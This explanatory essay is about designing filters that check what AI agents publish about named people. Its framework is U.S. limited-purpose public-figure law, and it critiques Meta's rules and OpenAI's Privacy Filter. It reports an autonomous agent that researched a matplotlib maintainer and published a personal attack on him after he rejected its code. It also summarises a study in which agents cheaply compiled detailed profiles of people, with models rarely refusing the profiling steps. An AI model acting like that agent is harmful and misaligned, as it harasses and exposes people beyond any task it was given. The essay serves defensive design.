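# Limited-purpose public figures in automated filters: classifying the person together with the topic

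## What an outbound filter decides and why public status matters

An outbound filter is a program that checks the text an AI agent has written before the agent publishes it. An AI agent here means a language model with tools that let it search the web, run commands and post pages without a person approving each step. When the text makes a claim about a named person, the filter passes it, edits it, blocks it or refers it to a human. The right choice depends partly on how public the person is. A limited-purpose public figure is someone who is public only in connection with a particular topic. For example, a schoolteacher who leads a campaign against an incinerator has opened her views on the incinerator to general discussion, but not her marriage.

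### The matplotlib incident

In February 2026 an agent under the name MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers who maintain matplotlib, a library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. The library has about 130 million downloads a month, according to Shambaugh (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, and AI tools had lately flooded it with poor contributions. The maintainers had therefore adopted a rule that a human who understands the change must stand behind any new code. On Tuesday, February 10, the agent submitted a small change intended to make the library faster, and Shambaugh closed it. The maintainers had set this particular task aside for beginners. Shambaugh later explained that he had spent longer writing it up than he would have needed to do the work himself, because the point was to teach somebody. (The maintainers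 went on to decide that the gain in speed varied too much between machines, so they would not have accepted the change from anyone.)

*Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), a log the agent posted the next day, lists the commands it had run. Under the comment "Research the target", one command fetched Shambaugh's profile on GitHub, the site that hosts the project's code, and another searched for the issues and code changes he had filed with matplotlib. The agent based its main argument on the results. Shambaugh had at least seven speed improvements of his own in the library, one with a 25% gain, and he had now closed one for which the agent claimed 36%. The agent included "Research is weaponizable" among the lessons in its log.

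The attack was about 1,100 words long and had Shambaugh's name in its title. The code decision prompted it, and the comparison with his own contributions at least concerned his work on the library. But the agent also wrote about his motives, claiming that he felt threatened, was insecure and was protecting a fiefdom. It called the decision discrimination. According to Shambaugh, it presented invented details as fact and searched the wider internet for personal information, which it used to argue that he was "better than this". The log shows only the GitHub searches. Each of these steps moved the text further from a volunteer's decision to close a code change and towards Shambaugh as a person.

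According to The Register's *AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request* (2026), the agent then posted a link to the attack under the closed contribution and added, "Judge the code, not the coder". Other maintainers objected, and on Wednesday an apology appeared under the agent's name. The Register found that the attack was gone from the blog by the time of its report, although Shambaugh's later account implies that it stayed up after the apology. A copy was still accessible in the site's version history. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online sided with the agent, generally where people had followed a link straight to its blog. The practical reason for checking text before publication is that a correction does not reach everyone who read the original.

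It is uncertain how much of this a human directed. The agent's operator came forward anonymously about six days after the attack, and Shambaugh published their account of a "social experiment" built on OpenClaw, an open-source platform for running agents. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work, and mostly answered its messages in five to ten words, such as "respond how you want". The operator denies having ordered the attack or read it beforehand, but nobody can verify this. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator instructed or approved the attack, and 5% that a human wrote it and posed as an agent. An activity record that Shambaugh compiled with a reader's help gives some evidence that the agent acted without direction, since the attack comes eight hours into a 59-hour stretch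 of work at regular intervals, day and night. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) thought that an OpenClaw agent might well do this on its own, but noted that an owner could also easily prompt it to. An outbound filter doesn't need the answer, because the text it has to check is the same in every case.

The operator also released the file of plain-English instructions that gave the agent its personality. If the file is genuine, it encouraged the agent to have strong opinions and to "call things out". It also told the agent not to be an asshole to people or leak anything private, but said everything else was "fair game". The rule against leaking private information did not restrain the agent here, because Shambaugh's profile and record of contributions were already on public pages, and so, presumably, was whatever else it found by searching.

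On February 13 the technology site Ars Technica ran an article about the incident with quotations that Shambaugh had never written or spoken. Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026), dated February 15, acknowledged that an AI tool had generated them. According to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* (2026), the reporter had tried to extract verbatim passages from Shambaugh's blog with one AI tool, which refused because the post discussed harassment. The reporter pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, got a paraphrase, and did not compare it with the original. The quotation that Shambaugh reproduced was false, but it was about AI agents and reputations, the subject he had been writing about in public, and it exposed nothing of his private life. A filter that checks only whether a statement suits the subject would have passed it. Truth needs a separate check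 because false statements do a different kind of harm from true private facts.

### What a profile costs

Shambaugh observed that targeted attacks of this intensity used to fall mainly on public figures. This was presumably partly because a person had to do the research. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of that work an agent can now do.

Their system, IcebergExplorer, starts with a person's full name and main affiliation. A language model writes search queries and scores each result for relevance to the person, novelty and likely value. The system then opens the promising pages, extracts passages, pictures and links about the person, and checks that they belong to the same individual. It adds each new fact to a profile or uses it to correct or delete an earlier fact. At the end of each round, the model draws conclusions from the whole profile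 and proposes where to search next. Chen and colleagues ran the system on 30 first authors from a computer science conference, who had all consented, and had people check every fact it returned. They also gave the same task to human experts.

| Who did the search | Facts per person | Facts correct | Average time | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IcebergExplorer with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 21 minutes | 3% |
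| IcebergExplorer with GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 5 minutes | 30% |
| IcebergExplorer with GPT-4.1 | 101 | 79% | 14 minutes | 3% |
| Human experts | 15 | 100% | 18 minutes | none reported |

A profile cost less than $3 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which took 21 minutes. The paper's abstract slightly overstates the results by listing over 90% accuracy within 10 minutes for under $3, which combines Gemini's price with the speed of other models. This hardly affects the conclusion that, for a few dollars at most, an agent finds several times as many facts as a human expert does in about the same time. The agent also makes more errors. At 93% accuracy, a profile of 96 facts contains six or seven false ones.

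Computer scientists leave an unusually rich public trail, and Chen and colleagues treat the exposure they measured as a likely upper bound. They also ran a second trial, in which 30 volunteers of varied ages and occupations checked their own profiles. Using GPT-4.1, the system found 68 valid facts per person in about six minutes, and the volunteers confirmed 92% as correct. Three quarters of them discovered information that someone had published without their consent. In one case, the system used location tags and restaurant posts on a hobby account to infer the volunteer's weekly commute, family home location and approximate income, none of which appeared in any single source. Sixty people is a small sample, and newer models have since replaced those in the study.

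Chen and colleagues instructed the models to refuse privacy-related tasks, then ran the profiling steps again. Three of the four models never refused, and GPT-4o refused in about 7% of cases at only one step, probably because each step, taken alone, looks like routine text processing. This suggests that a developer should not count on the model to stop while it is still gathering material. An outbound filter acts later, when the agent has chosen what to say and about whom, but the experiment did not test such filters.

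### What the filter receives and returns

The filter receives the agent's draft and a note of its subject and where the agent means to publish it. It first divides the draft into statements, each a single assertion about a named person. Since two people can share a name, it has to establish which person is meant. It learns about the dispute from a controversy record, which is a stored description of the question in dispute, the dates, the participants, their roles and the sources. It then returns a decision on each statement.

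In an invented case, a schoolteacher named Mara Quinn leads a campaign against a planned waste incinerator, and an agent has drafted an article about the plan. The filter passes a statement that Quinn told a public meeting the traffic forecast was too low. In another statement, it keeps the date of her next rally but removes her home address. It blocks a sentence about treatment she once received for depression. The draft also includes an allegation that a rival waste company has been paying her. The filter refers this to a human because it would matter a great deal to anyone weighing her arguments, but would do her serious harm if it were wrong.

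Blocking every name would be far simpler, and it may be sensible for some agents, such as one that only submits code. It fails as a general rule because people make decisions that others have good reason to criticize. People can fairly argue about whether a project as widely used as matplotlib should reject working code because of who or what wrote it. A human contributor with the same grievance could reasonably have named the maintainer who made the decision and pointed to his record on similar changes. Blocking names would also hurt news reporting, since The Register could not have covered the incident properly without saying whom the agent had attacked. Replacing the name with a description does not help much, because readers can get from "the maintainer who closed the contribution" to Shambaugh in one click.

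A filter that passes every name is no better, given what an agent can collect for $3. Nor is it enough to pass whatever is already on a public page, because a fact can be public and still not belong in an article about an incinerator. The MJ Rathbun instructions came close to using that rule. In a survey of 60 people, Chen and colleagues found that respondents rated conclusions pieced together from many sources as a significantly worse invasion than facts inferred from a single source. Respondents disagreed widely over whether looking into someone's public information is an invasion at all.

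### Three kinds of person

The filter also needs some idea of how far, and on which topics, it has become proper to discuss a person publicly. Three categories are useful here.

A private individual is someone who is neither widely famous nor prominent in any public dispute. Most people are private individuals, including most people who have a social media account or a page on an employer's website.

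An all-purpose public figure is so widely known that the law treats them as public in all aspects of life. Few people are this well known, and a typical example is a film star whose name is familiar in most households.

A limited-purpose public figure is public only for a particular controversy in which they play a prominent part. A controversy in this sense is a real dispute, already discussed in public, whose outcome affects people beyond those directly involved. Quinn fits the description as long as the subject is the incinerator. On her health, her family and her work in the classroom she is as private as her neighbors, unless one of these turns out to bear on her part in the campaign. (Courts settle such cases with a three-step test.)

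The filter's public-status categories are borrowed from United States libel law, where courts use them to decide how much a person must prove to win a suit over a false statement.

Shambaugh's case shows how much a person's public status depends on the subject. On the morning of February 10 he was, on any ordinary reading, a private individual who did volunteer work on a piece of software. A week later he had written several widely read posts about AI agents and reputation and had spoken to a number of reporters. He had arguably become a public participant on that subject, and an agent drafting an article about it could hardly leave him out. His personal life was still not a topic for that article. A filter given only his name, or only the subject of the draft, could not separate his public role from his personal life. It needs both because it has to decide whether each statement about a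 particular person may be published in a text on a particular subject.

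## The legal test for limited-purpose public figures

A libel ruling in the United States, much like a filter's classification, can depend on who the person is, what the text is about, or both. In the early 1970s, some courts considered only the topic. The Supreme Court ended this in 1974, in a case about a Chicago lawyer, and six years later a federal appeals court turned the Supreme Court's reasoning into a three-step test.

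### Gertz and the two reasons for treating public figures differently

In 1968 a Chicago policeman named Richard Nuccio shot and killed a youth named Nelson, and a court convicted him of second-degree murder. Nelson's family hired the lawyer Elmer Gertz to sue Nuccio for damages. In March 1969 *American Opinion*, the monthly magazine of the anti-communist John Birch Society, ran an article presenting the prosecution as part of a communist campaign against the police. The article called Gertz an architect of the "frame-up", a "Leninist" and a "Communist-fronter", and implied that he had a criminal record. The managing editor did not check these claims, all of which were false. Gertz had played no part in the prosecution.

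Gertz sued, and a jury awarded him $50,000. The trial judge set the verdict aside because the article concerned a matter of public interest, and a court of appeals agreed. On that reasoning, anyone named in a discussion of an important topic would have to meet the harder standard of proof, however obscure they were. Five justices of the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that view in *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974).

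The harder standard is actual malice, which means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Despite its name, it has nothing to do with spite. The Court had introduced the standard for public officials in 1964 and extended it to public figures in 1967, to keep the fear of lawsuits from silencing the press. A plaintiff has to prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, and many who deserve to win cannot. The publisher must have been well aware that the statement was probably false, so failure to investigate is not enough. The court of appeals thought that Gertz had not proved this about the *American Opinion* editor, who knew nothing about him except what the article contained. Private plaintiffs can win with less. Each state sets its own standard for them but must require some fault, such as negligence.

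The Court gave two reasons for requiring more of public figures than of private people. The first was that public figures usually have better access to the media, so they can answer a false statement themselves. The justices conceded in a footnote that a rebuttal seldom undoes the harm, and they put more weight on the second reason, assumed risk. People who take a leading part in a public dispute to influence it invite comment and have to expect that some of it will be wrong, while private people have not accepted that risk.

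Both reasons apply only to some topics. Reporters who cover the incinerator will call Mara Quinn for comment and will probably print her correction if someone misquotes her traffic figures. She has no comparable audience for a correction about her marriage, and she did not invite comment on it by speaking at a public meeting.

The Court therefore separated all-purpose from limited-purpose public figures. Someone who enters a particular controversy, or whom events draw into it, "thereby becomes a public figure for a limited range of issues". Gertz fitted neither category. He had been an officer of civic and professional groups and had published several books, but none of the prospective jurors had heard of him. In the Nuccio affair he had attended the coroner's inquest for a client and had never discussed the litigation with the press. The Court ordered a new trial, where he could win compensation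 for actual injury without proving actual malice. The second jury awarded him $400,000, including $300,000 in punitive damages, which the Court had allowed only on proof of actual malice. An appeals court upheld the award in 1982.

Courts still limit the actual malice requirement by topic. The staff summary of the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Planet Aid v. Reveal* (2022) explains that limited-purpose public figures must prove actual malice only for speech that touches on the issues for which they are public figures.

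### The three steps in Waldbaum

The Supreme Court described the limited-purpose public figure without explaining how to recognize one. Judge Tamm (1980), writing for the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., set out a procedure for doing so in *Eric Waldbaum, Appellant, v. Fairchild Publications, Inc*.

In January 1971, Eric Waldbaum became president of Greenbelt Consumer Services, a customer-owned cooperative that ran supermarkets, furniture shops and service stations. It was the second largest cooperative in the country, with about 38,500 members by the time he left. Waldbaum campaigned for unit pricing, which shows shoppers what a product costs per ounce or pound, and for open dating, which puts a readable date on food packages. He invited the press and public to meetings on subjects from supermarket practices to energy legislation. He also consolidated the business to get rid of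 unprofitable outlets.

Greenbelt's board dismissed Waldbaum on March 16, 1976. Six days later *Supermarket News*, a trade publication, named his temporary replacement in a short item and reported that the co-op had been "losing money the past year and retrenching". Waldbaum sued for $75,000, claiming that Greenbelt had been neither losing money nor retrenching and that the report had damaged his reputation as a businessman. He admitted that he could not prove actual malice, and the publisher admitted that he was not an all-purpose public figure. The case therefore depended entirely on whether he was a limited-purpose public figure.

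A court first isolates the controversy. Under Tamm's test, people must already have been discussing a specific question in public, and a reasonable person must have expected the outcome to affect others besides the participants. A subject that people merely find interesting does not qualify. Press coverage of the debate is useful evidence of a controversy, but newsworthiness alone is not, because somebody in the press always thought the subject of the disputed article worth covering. A judge may not ask whether the public ought to care, since that would let the government decide what people debate. Tamm found that at least two controversies existed before the article appeared, one over whether cooperatives were a viable form of business and another over the wisdom of policies that Greenbelt was pioneering. The two overlapped, and he noted elsewhere that a person can be a public figure for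 one phase of a dispute and a private figure for the rest.

The court then examines the plaintiff's role in the dispute, which must be more than minor. The plaintiff must have been trying to influence the outcome, or must have held a position from which people could realistically expect them to affect it. Running a prominent company doesn't by itself meet this requirement, because many executives only announce and administer policies that others have made. Waldbaum's testimony showed that he was behind many of the cooperative's most disputed policies. He held press conferences about them and insisted on approving the information that went into Greenbelt's monthly newspaper.

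Waldbaum was not especially well known, however. The publisher submitted 31 press clippings. Twenty-two came from his presidency or concerned his hiring and dismissal, and only ten of those named him. The clippings came from just two newspapers, so the true total may have been higher, but a filter that measured public status by counting news stories could easily have missed him. Tamm relied much more on what Waldbaum had done than on how often reporters had written about him.

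Finally, the statement must be germane, meaning related to the plaintiff's part in the controversy. Tamm accepted that statements about a person's talents, education, experience and motives could qualify, because they can help the public decide whether to listen to that person. A false statement wholly unrelated to the controversy gets no special protection.

"Losing money" does not obviously meet this condition, because the item contained nothing about unit pricing, open dating or the merits of cooperatives. Tamm argued that Waldbaum had been trying to change how other firms did business, so whether a company that followed his policies was making a profit was strong evidence on whether others should copy them. By advocating the policies, Tamm reasoned, he had accepted the risk that reporters would look at the results. This seems right, but it depends on the dispute. If Waldbaum had been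 campaigning only on fuel allocation, the public would have learned much less from his supermarkets' profits about whether to listen to him.

The disputed words are also about the cooperative. A filter that collected only sentences naming Waldbaum would have missed them, even though a reader would naturally connect a year of losses with the president the board had just dismissed. When the filter picks out a draft's statements about a person, it has to include statements about an organization that reflect on whoever was running it.

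The court ruled for the publisher without deciding whether Greenbelt had been losing money. Waldbaum received no damages, even though he may well have been right about the accounts.

### The test written as a function

For a program, Tamm's test can take the form of a function with five arguments. It returns "true" if the person counts as a limited-purpose public figure for one particular statement:

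```
limited_public(person, controversy, statement, date, audience) =
    dispute(controversy, date)
    and role(person, controversy, date, audience)
    and germane(statement, person, controversy)
```

Tamm has courts first check whether the person is a public figure for all purposes. If they are not, and any of the three conditions fails, they are a private figure for that statement. Tamm did not write the test this way, but most of the arguments come directly from his opinion.

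| Argument | Words in the opinion | Value in Waldbaum's case |
|---|---|---|
| Person | "the plaintiff's role in it" | Eric Waldbaum, president of Greenbelt until six days earlier |
| Controversy | "a specific public dispute" | Whether cooperatives were viable and whether Greenbelt's policies were wise |
| Statement | "germane to the plaintiff's participation in the controversy" | Greenbelt had been losing money and retrenching |
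| Date | "what already were disputes" | March 22, 1976 |
| Audience | "the segment of the audience to which he is well known" | Readers of a supermarket trade publication |

Changing one argument at a time shows why the function needs each of them. If the statement had been about Waldbaum's divorce, the function would have returned "false", even with the same person, controversy, date and readers. Changing the date could change the result for some topics but not others. Before he joined Greenbelt, Waldbaum was a vice-president of Hill's Supermarkets in New York and already a leading advocate of unit pricing. For an article published in 1970, he might have been a public figure on unit pricing but a private individual in the dispute over cooperatives. The function also needs the date because Tamm has courts consider only the facts from before publication, so that a publisher can't make somebody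 a public figure by attacking them.

The idea that a plaintiff's status can depend on the audience has the weakest support. It comes from footnote 22 of *Waldbaum*, where Judge Tamm was discussing all-purpose public figures. He concluded that a plaintiff need not be famous nationwide, only where the defamation was published. If the publication also reached people elsewhere, Tamm suggested that it "might be appropriate" to treat the plaintiff as a public figure for readers who know him well and as a private one for the others. He did not need to settle the point because nobody claimed that Waldbaum was generally famous.

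It is also unclear how far the suggestion extends to limited-purpose figures, whose status depends more on what they do in a dispute than on how many people recognize them. Quinn leads her campaign whether or not a reader in another state has heard of her. The suggestion is more useful for a local television weatherman, who may be well known in one county and unknown everywhere else. An agent that posts to the open web can't show one text to the county and another to everybody else, so the cautious course is to treat him as private, as it would for the wider audience.

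The function returns a status, but the filter must still decide whether to publish. Courts apply the test to false statements, and a finding that the plaintiff is a public figure means only that the publisher is not liable for an honest mistake, not that the mistake was acceptable to print. A filter that treated "true" as permission to publish would allow unchecked accusations like the one in *American Opinion*, as long as the target was prominent enough. The filter should use the law's distinction between topics but not its tolerance for error.

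### The Fourth Circuit's five factors

Federal appeals courts do not all use the same wording. The Fourth Circuit, which covers Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia and the Carolinas, set out five requirements in *Fitzgerald v. Penthouse International* (1982):

1. The plaintiff could reach the public effectively, for example through the press.
2. The plaintiff chose to take a prominent part in a public controversy.
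3. The plaintiff was trying to affect how the dispute turned out.
4. The dispute was already under way when the publisher made the defamatory statement.
5. The plaintiff had not lost public-figure status by then.

The two courts would classify most plaintiffs the same way. Waldbaum probably meets all five requirements, since he held press conferences, chose to promote his policies and wanted other firms to adopt them. The dispute was under way before the article appeared, and the board had dismissed him less than a week earlier.

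The two tests could give different answers for someone who matters to a dispute without having sought a part in it. Suppose a private consultant wrote the traffic forecast for the incinerator, and the town council has said the forecast will decide its vote. The consultant has never spoken to a reporter or taken a side. Under Tamm's test he might be a public figure, because people could realistically expect his position to affect the outcome. Tamm accepted that a person may become prominent in a dispute against their will and still invite comment on it, unless they reject any role in the debate. On a plain reading of the Fourth Circuit's list, the consultant is private, because he did not volunteer for prominence or try to influence the vote. He may also lack practical access to the press, which the Fourth Circuit made a separate requirement and Tamm treated as something that usually follows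 from prominence.

The Fourth Circuit's five factors also don't include a separate test of whether the statement was germane to the controversy. This may make little difference in court, because judges start from the controversy that gave rise to the defamation, and Gertz confines the plaintiff's public-figure status to a limited range of issues. But it would matter a great deal in an automated filter. If the filter followed the five factors literally, it would classify Quinn as a public figure in the incinerator dispute and then have no further condition that could block a sentence about her depression.

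A filter can take the stricter answer on each point. It would then treat the consultant as private until he chose to join the debate, and it would still check whether every statement about Quinn relates to her part in the campaign. But the agent would sometimes have to leave out criticism of the consultant that a court following Tamm would protect.

### Walters v. OpenAI

In 2025 a Georgia state court considered whether Mark Walters, about whom ChatGPT had produced a false claim, was a public figure. Walters is a nationally syndicated radio host who bills himself as "the loudest voice in America fighting for gun rights". According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary of the case, *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), the journalist Frederick Riehl was researching a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had brought against Washington state's attorney general. He pasted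 parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. He then gave it a link to the complaint. ChatGPT said at first that it could not open links, but after repeated attempts it produced a summary in which the suit accused Walters, supposedly the foundation's treasurer and chief financial officer, of embezzlement. Walters was not a party to the suit, as Lambert notes in *Defamation in the AI Age*. Riehl established within an hour and a half that the summary was false.

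Walters sued OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. In its request for judgment without a trial, OpenAI (2024) called him "a Nationally Known Public Figure". Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company on May 19, 2025, the ABA Journal reported. According to Loeb & Loeb, she made a narrower finding about his status, that he was "at a minimum" a limited-purpose public figure in connection with speech on gun rights and the Constitution. Her reasons match the two in Gertz. He had voluntarily joined the public discussion as a commentator, and he could answer false statements before a large radio audience. The law professor Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, quotes her figure of 1.2 million users for each 15-minute segment.

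Walters therefore had to prove actual malice and could not. The court looked at OpenAI's conduct and accepted unrebutted expert testimony that the company had taken extensive steps to reduce false output. Goldman takes this to mean that any developer who takes such steps is safe from a finding of actual malice, which would make public status extremely important in suits over AI output. If Goldman is right, limited-purpose public figures would have almost no remedy for a chatbot's false statements about the topic on which they are public figures.

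The finding on status did not decide the case, because the court also held that a reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as fact, that Walters had not shown even negligence, and that he had suffered no damage, as he admitted. The first point would be harder to establish for an agent that publishes its own articles. Riehl had seen repeated warnings about errors and didn't believe what he read, but someone who follows a link to an agent's blog may see no warning.

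ChatGPT's embezzlement claim about Walters is probably germane under Tamm's test because it bears on his motives. The supposed victim was a gun-rights foundation, and Goldman notes that Walters was one of its media spokespeople. Listeners deciding whether to trust an advocate would reasonably want to know whether he had stolen from his own cause. Talkers, a trade publication for talk radio, objected that the claim had nothing to do with what Walters was known for. He had never discussed nonprofits or financial misconduct on the air, so his visibility on one subject counted against him on another. That would be a good objection if ChatGPT had accused him of stealing from an organization unrelated to his advocacy, such as a hospital.

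The first step is harder. "Gun rights" is a broad subject, but Tamm required a specific question that people were already disputing. The foundation's quarrel with the attorney general might qualify, since it concerned whether a state official had harassed a group over its political beliefs. The court would then have had to ask whether Walters played a prominent part in that quarrel, and his general commentary on the Second Amendment doesn't establish that he did. A filter that accepts a broad subject in place of a specific dispute will classify too many people as public figures.

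### Whether the test is predictable enough to automate

A federal trial judge in Georgia complained in *Rosanova v. Playboy Enterprises* (1976) that defining public figures is like trying to "nail a jellyfish to the wall". The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, quoted the line in *Trotter v. Jack Anderson Enterprises* (1987), and others have repeated it since. Judges find the task hard even after hearing evidence from both sides, so a program that reads a draft in a few seconds might seem to have little chance of getting it right.

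The history of Gertz gives the complaint some support, because the courts disagreed on the same facts. The trial judge decided that Gertz was not a public figure. The court of appeals doubted this, citing his considerable stature as a lawyer, author and lecturer. The U.S. Supreme Court then found it "plain" that he was private.

Tamm admitted that no litmus test exists. He said courts should ask what a reasonable person would conclude from all the facts, ignoring what the reporter believed and what the individual privately intended. The press and the individual can then judge the person's status in advance "against the same yardstick". He thought both needed this, because editors who cannot predict a ruling may hold back a story they are entitled to print, and a citizen who cannot predict it may stay out of public life for fear of losing legal protection or having private matters exposed.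 Quinn should be able to work out, before she speaks at her first meeting, which parts of her life she is opening to comment.

This answers only part of the objection. Under a shared standard, everyone considers the same facts, but reasonable people can still weigh them differently. The test does suit a program much better than actual malice does, because the evidence is mostly public, such as news coverage, speeches and dates. A program can look these up, but it has no good way to find out what an editor believed.

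A filter can also refer a doubtful statement to a human reviewer, whereas a judge has to rule one way or the other. The referral is more useful if the filter reports its result for each of the three conditions separately. For the claim about Walters, the reviewer would then see that he was clearly prominent as a commentator, but that it was unclear which dispute he had been prominent in.

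## Why one label per person gives wrong answers

A person-level label is one value, such as "public" or "private", that a filter attaches to a person and applies to every statement about them. It is the simplest way for an outbound filter to account for public status, because the filter only has to look up a name. But Mara Quinn is a public figure only on the incinerator, so any single label will be wrong for some statements about her.

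### The minimum number of errors

The argument has three premises:

1. An agent may write both germane and non-germane statements about the same person.
2. The filter should pass the germane statements and block the others.
3. A person-level label makes the filter treat every statement about that person the same way.

Suppose a draft contains g germane statements about someone and u statements that are not germane, all of them true. If the person is labeled "public", the filter passes everything, including the u statements it should block. If the person is labeled "private", it blocks everything, including the g statements it should pass. Either way, the filter makes at least min(g, u) errors.

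An agent's draft about the incinerator might include these ten statements about Quinn:

| Statement | Type of information | Germane? |
|---|---|---|
| She told a public meeting that the traffic forecast was too low | Campaigning | Yes |
| She started a petition to delay the council's vote | Campaigning | Yes |
| She met the mayor to argue against the plan | Campaigning | Yes |
| Her leaflet gave the wrong figure for emissions | Campaigning | Yes |
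| She told the meeting that her asthma was one reason she opposed the plan | Health | Yes |
| She had her pupils write to the council about the plan | Work | Yes |
| She once received treatment for depression | Health | No |
| She has separated from her husband | Family | No |
| Her son failed his final exams | Family | No |
| A parent complained about how she graded an essay | Work | No |

Here g is 6 and u is 4, so labeling the person "public" wrongly passes four statements, and labeling them "private" wrongly blocks six. Even the better label, "public", gets 40% of the statements wrong. Tossing a coin for each statement would get five wrong on average.

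The first premise is false for most people. They have no part in any public controversy, so g is zero and the label "private" is always right for them. The second premise is a judgment about what an agent ought to publish, not a rule of libel law. People who think anyone may repeat a true fact from a public page will reject that premise. But anyone who agrees that Quinn's depression doesn't belong in an article about an incinerator accepts it for at least one statement.

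Designers have the most freedom to change the third premise. They might add another value for the label, such as "limited". That doesn't help if the filter still passes or blocks everything under that value. If the filter refers everything to a human, somebody has to read all ten statements, including the ones about the petition and the mayor. And if "limited" means that the filter checks what each statement is about, the filter is no longer deciding by the label alone.

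### Judging by the person alone

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, sorts people into categories to decide how harshly its users may write about them. Meta's *Definition of Public Figures* (2020), a paper for the company's policy forum, listed the rules then in force. People counted as public figures if they held or were running for political office, worked as writers or speakers for a news publication, or had at least 100,000 followers on one social media account. They also counted if their names had appeared in the title, subtitle or preview of five news articles within two years. The paper acknowledged that nobody had documented a reason for the 100,000 threshold. It proposed raising the threshold to one million and counting only names that appeared in article titles.

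Suppose an outbound filter used the rule about headlines. While Quinn has four headlines, the filter treats her as private and blocks her petition. When the local paper names her in a fifth headline about the incinerator, the filter treats her as public and passes the sentence about her depression. Total errors fall from six to four, but she has done nothing to invite discussion of her health.

A designer could also let a model decide who is famous. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* while building a benchmark of 584 images to test whether AI advice is safe for a particular user. They told a model to reject any image that clearly showed a private individual's identifiable face. The model was to keep an image if it could "reasonably recognize or name" the person as a well-known public figure, such as a politician or an athlete, or if it was unsure.

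Sun and colleagues used their prompt to collect data, not to check what an agent was about to publish. If an outbound filter used the same prompt, a person's public status would depend on whether the model had learned their face. A newer model might recognize more people, who would lose their protection without having done anything. The exemption also covers the whole image. One of the benchmark's sources was a Reddit forum about medicine, and under this prompt a picture of a famous athlete passes whether it shows them in a race or in a hospital bed.

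OpenAI's Privacy Filter, released in April 2026, is a small, freely available model that finds personal details so that another program can mask them. It relies on the surrounding text instead of a list of famous people. Its eight labels cover names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers and secrets such as passwords. OpenAI (2026) defines the label for names, private_person, as "the name of a private person", including usernames that identify someone.

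The model divides a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and scores each token against 33 classes. One class is for ordinary text. The other 32 are four for each of the eight labels, and they show whether a token begins a personal detail, continues it, ends it or is the whole detail. A second step chooses the most plausible sequence of classes, so that a full name is marked as a single detail.

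OpenAI claims in its announcement that the model can better distinguish public information, which a program should keep, from information about a private individual. The benchmark scores do not measure this directly. On PII-Masking-300k, a large collection of artificial texts in several languages, 94% of the tokens the model marked were personal details (precision), and it marked 98% of those it should have (recall). After OpenAI corrected for details that the benchmark's labels had missed, precision rose to 97% and recall stayed at 98%.

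These are good results for finding names. But OpenAI converted every labeled first name, surname, title and username into private_person to match the benchmark's categories to its own, so a model could score very well without being able to tell public figures from private people.

If an outbound filter used the released model unchanged, it might mask Quinn's name in the sentence about the traffic forecast. It would probably leave "She once received treatment for depression" alone, because the sentence contains no name and none of the eight labels covers health. These errors would arise partly because OpenAI built the model for other jobs, such as cleaning logs and preparing training data, where losing a name often matters less. OpenAI also warns users not to treat the output as a guarantee of anonymity.

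An example from the announcement shows the same problem. A work email confirms when a product will launch, and the masked version replaces the launch date with a label for private dates. OpenAI defines that label as covering dates that identify a private person, such as a date of birth. The launch date identifies nobody, and it was one of the email's main points.

### How much context the label can use

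Privacy Filter may be unable to adjust its label for Quinn when the text identifying Quinn as a campaigner is far from the name. It accepts texts of up to 128,000 tokens, but in each processing layer a token can draw only on the 128 tokens before it and the 128 after it, or roughly 100 words in each direction.

The model has eight of these layers, and information can move a little further at each one. In principle a clue could travel up to 1,024 tokens, or very roughly 750 words, but the model may not make good use of a clue at that distance.

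OpenAI used about 3,600 short artificial examples to test how much nearby clues help the model find details. In some examples, a phrase such as "This is my home landline number" came before the detail. In others, it came after the detail or was left out. The table gives the share of details the model found.

| Label | No clue | Clue before | Clue after |
|---|---|---|---|
| private_person | 88.5% | 99.4% | 95.5% |
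| private_phone | 31.8% | 91.9% | 57.4% |
| private_address | 21.4% | 41.4% | 36.8% |
| All eight labels | 58.4% | 86.3% | 70.5% |

The clue adds little to the detection of names, which usually look like names, but detecting phone numbers depends on it heavily. The model missed more than half of the addresses even when the clue came immediately before them. This matters because a home address is among the most dangerous things an agent can publish.

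In a harder test, the writer introduced a code word early in the text and used it much later. For example, the writer said "marigold" would mean their electricity account number, but gave the number only after a long stretch of unrelated conversation. The model found fewer of these details as the distance grew. OpenAI suspects the model's training data contained too few such cases, though the limited window may also contribute.

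The text explaining Quinn's role in the controversy could be just as far away. An article might introduce her campaign in its first paragraph and mention her depression 2,000 words later. By then the introduction is too far back for the model to use, even in theory. A label that depends on nearby text could therefore treat her as public in one paragraph and private in another, regardless of what each paragraph discloses.

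A developer also can't give Privacy Filter a new rule for what counts as private without training it further, which is called fine-tuning. OpenAI tried this with SPY, a collection of artificial legal questions and medical consultations in which only details about the person asking count as private. Without fine-tuning, 41% of the tokens the model marked were correct, partly because it marked details about other people. Fine-tuning on a tenth of the available examples raised that share to 96%.

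This is encouraging because it shows that the model can learn a rule about whose details matter, but the rule in SPY is the same for every document. The incinerator article and an article about a school budget need different rules, perhaps for the same person, and no one will retrain a model for each article. Pasting the controversy record above the draft may not help either, because OpenAI trained the model to label details, not to follow instructions in the text.

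### Adding the type of information

The 2020 Meta paper recommended a new category called "limited scope public figures". The name closely resembles the legal term, but the category works differently. Meta proposed it for people whose "primary fame" was limited to human rights activism or journalism, or who had become famous involuntarily. People with broader fame would remain ordinary public figures. The paper's example was Angelina Jolie, who is both an actress and an activist. A reporter, Anatoly Kurmanaev, would move into the new category.

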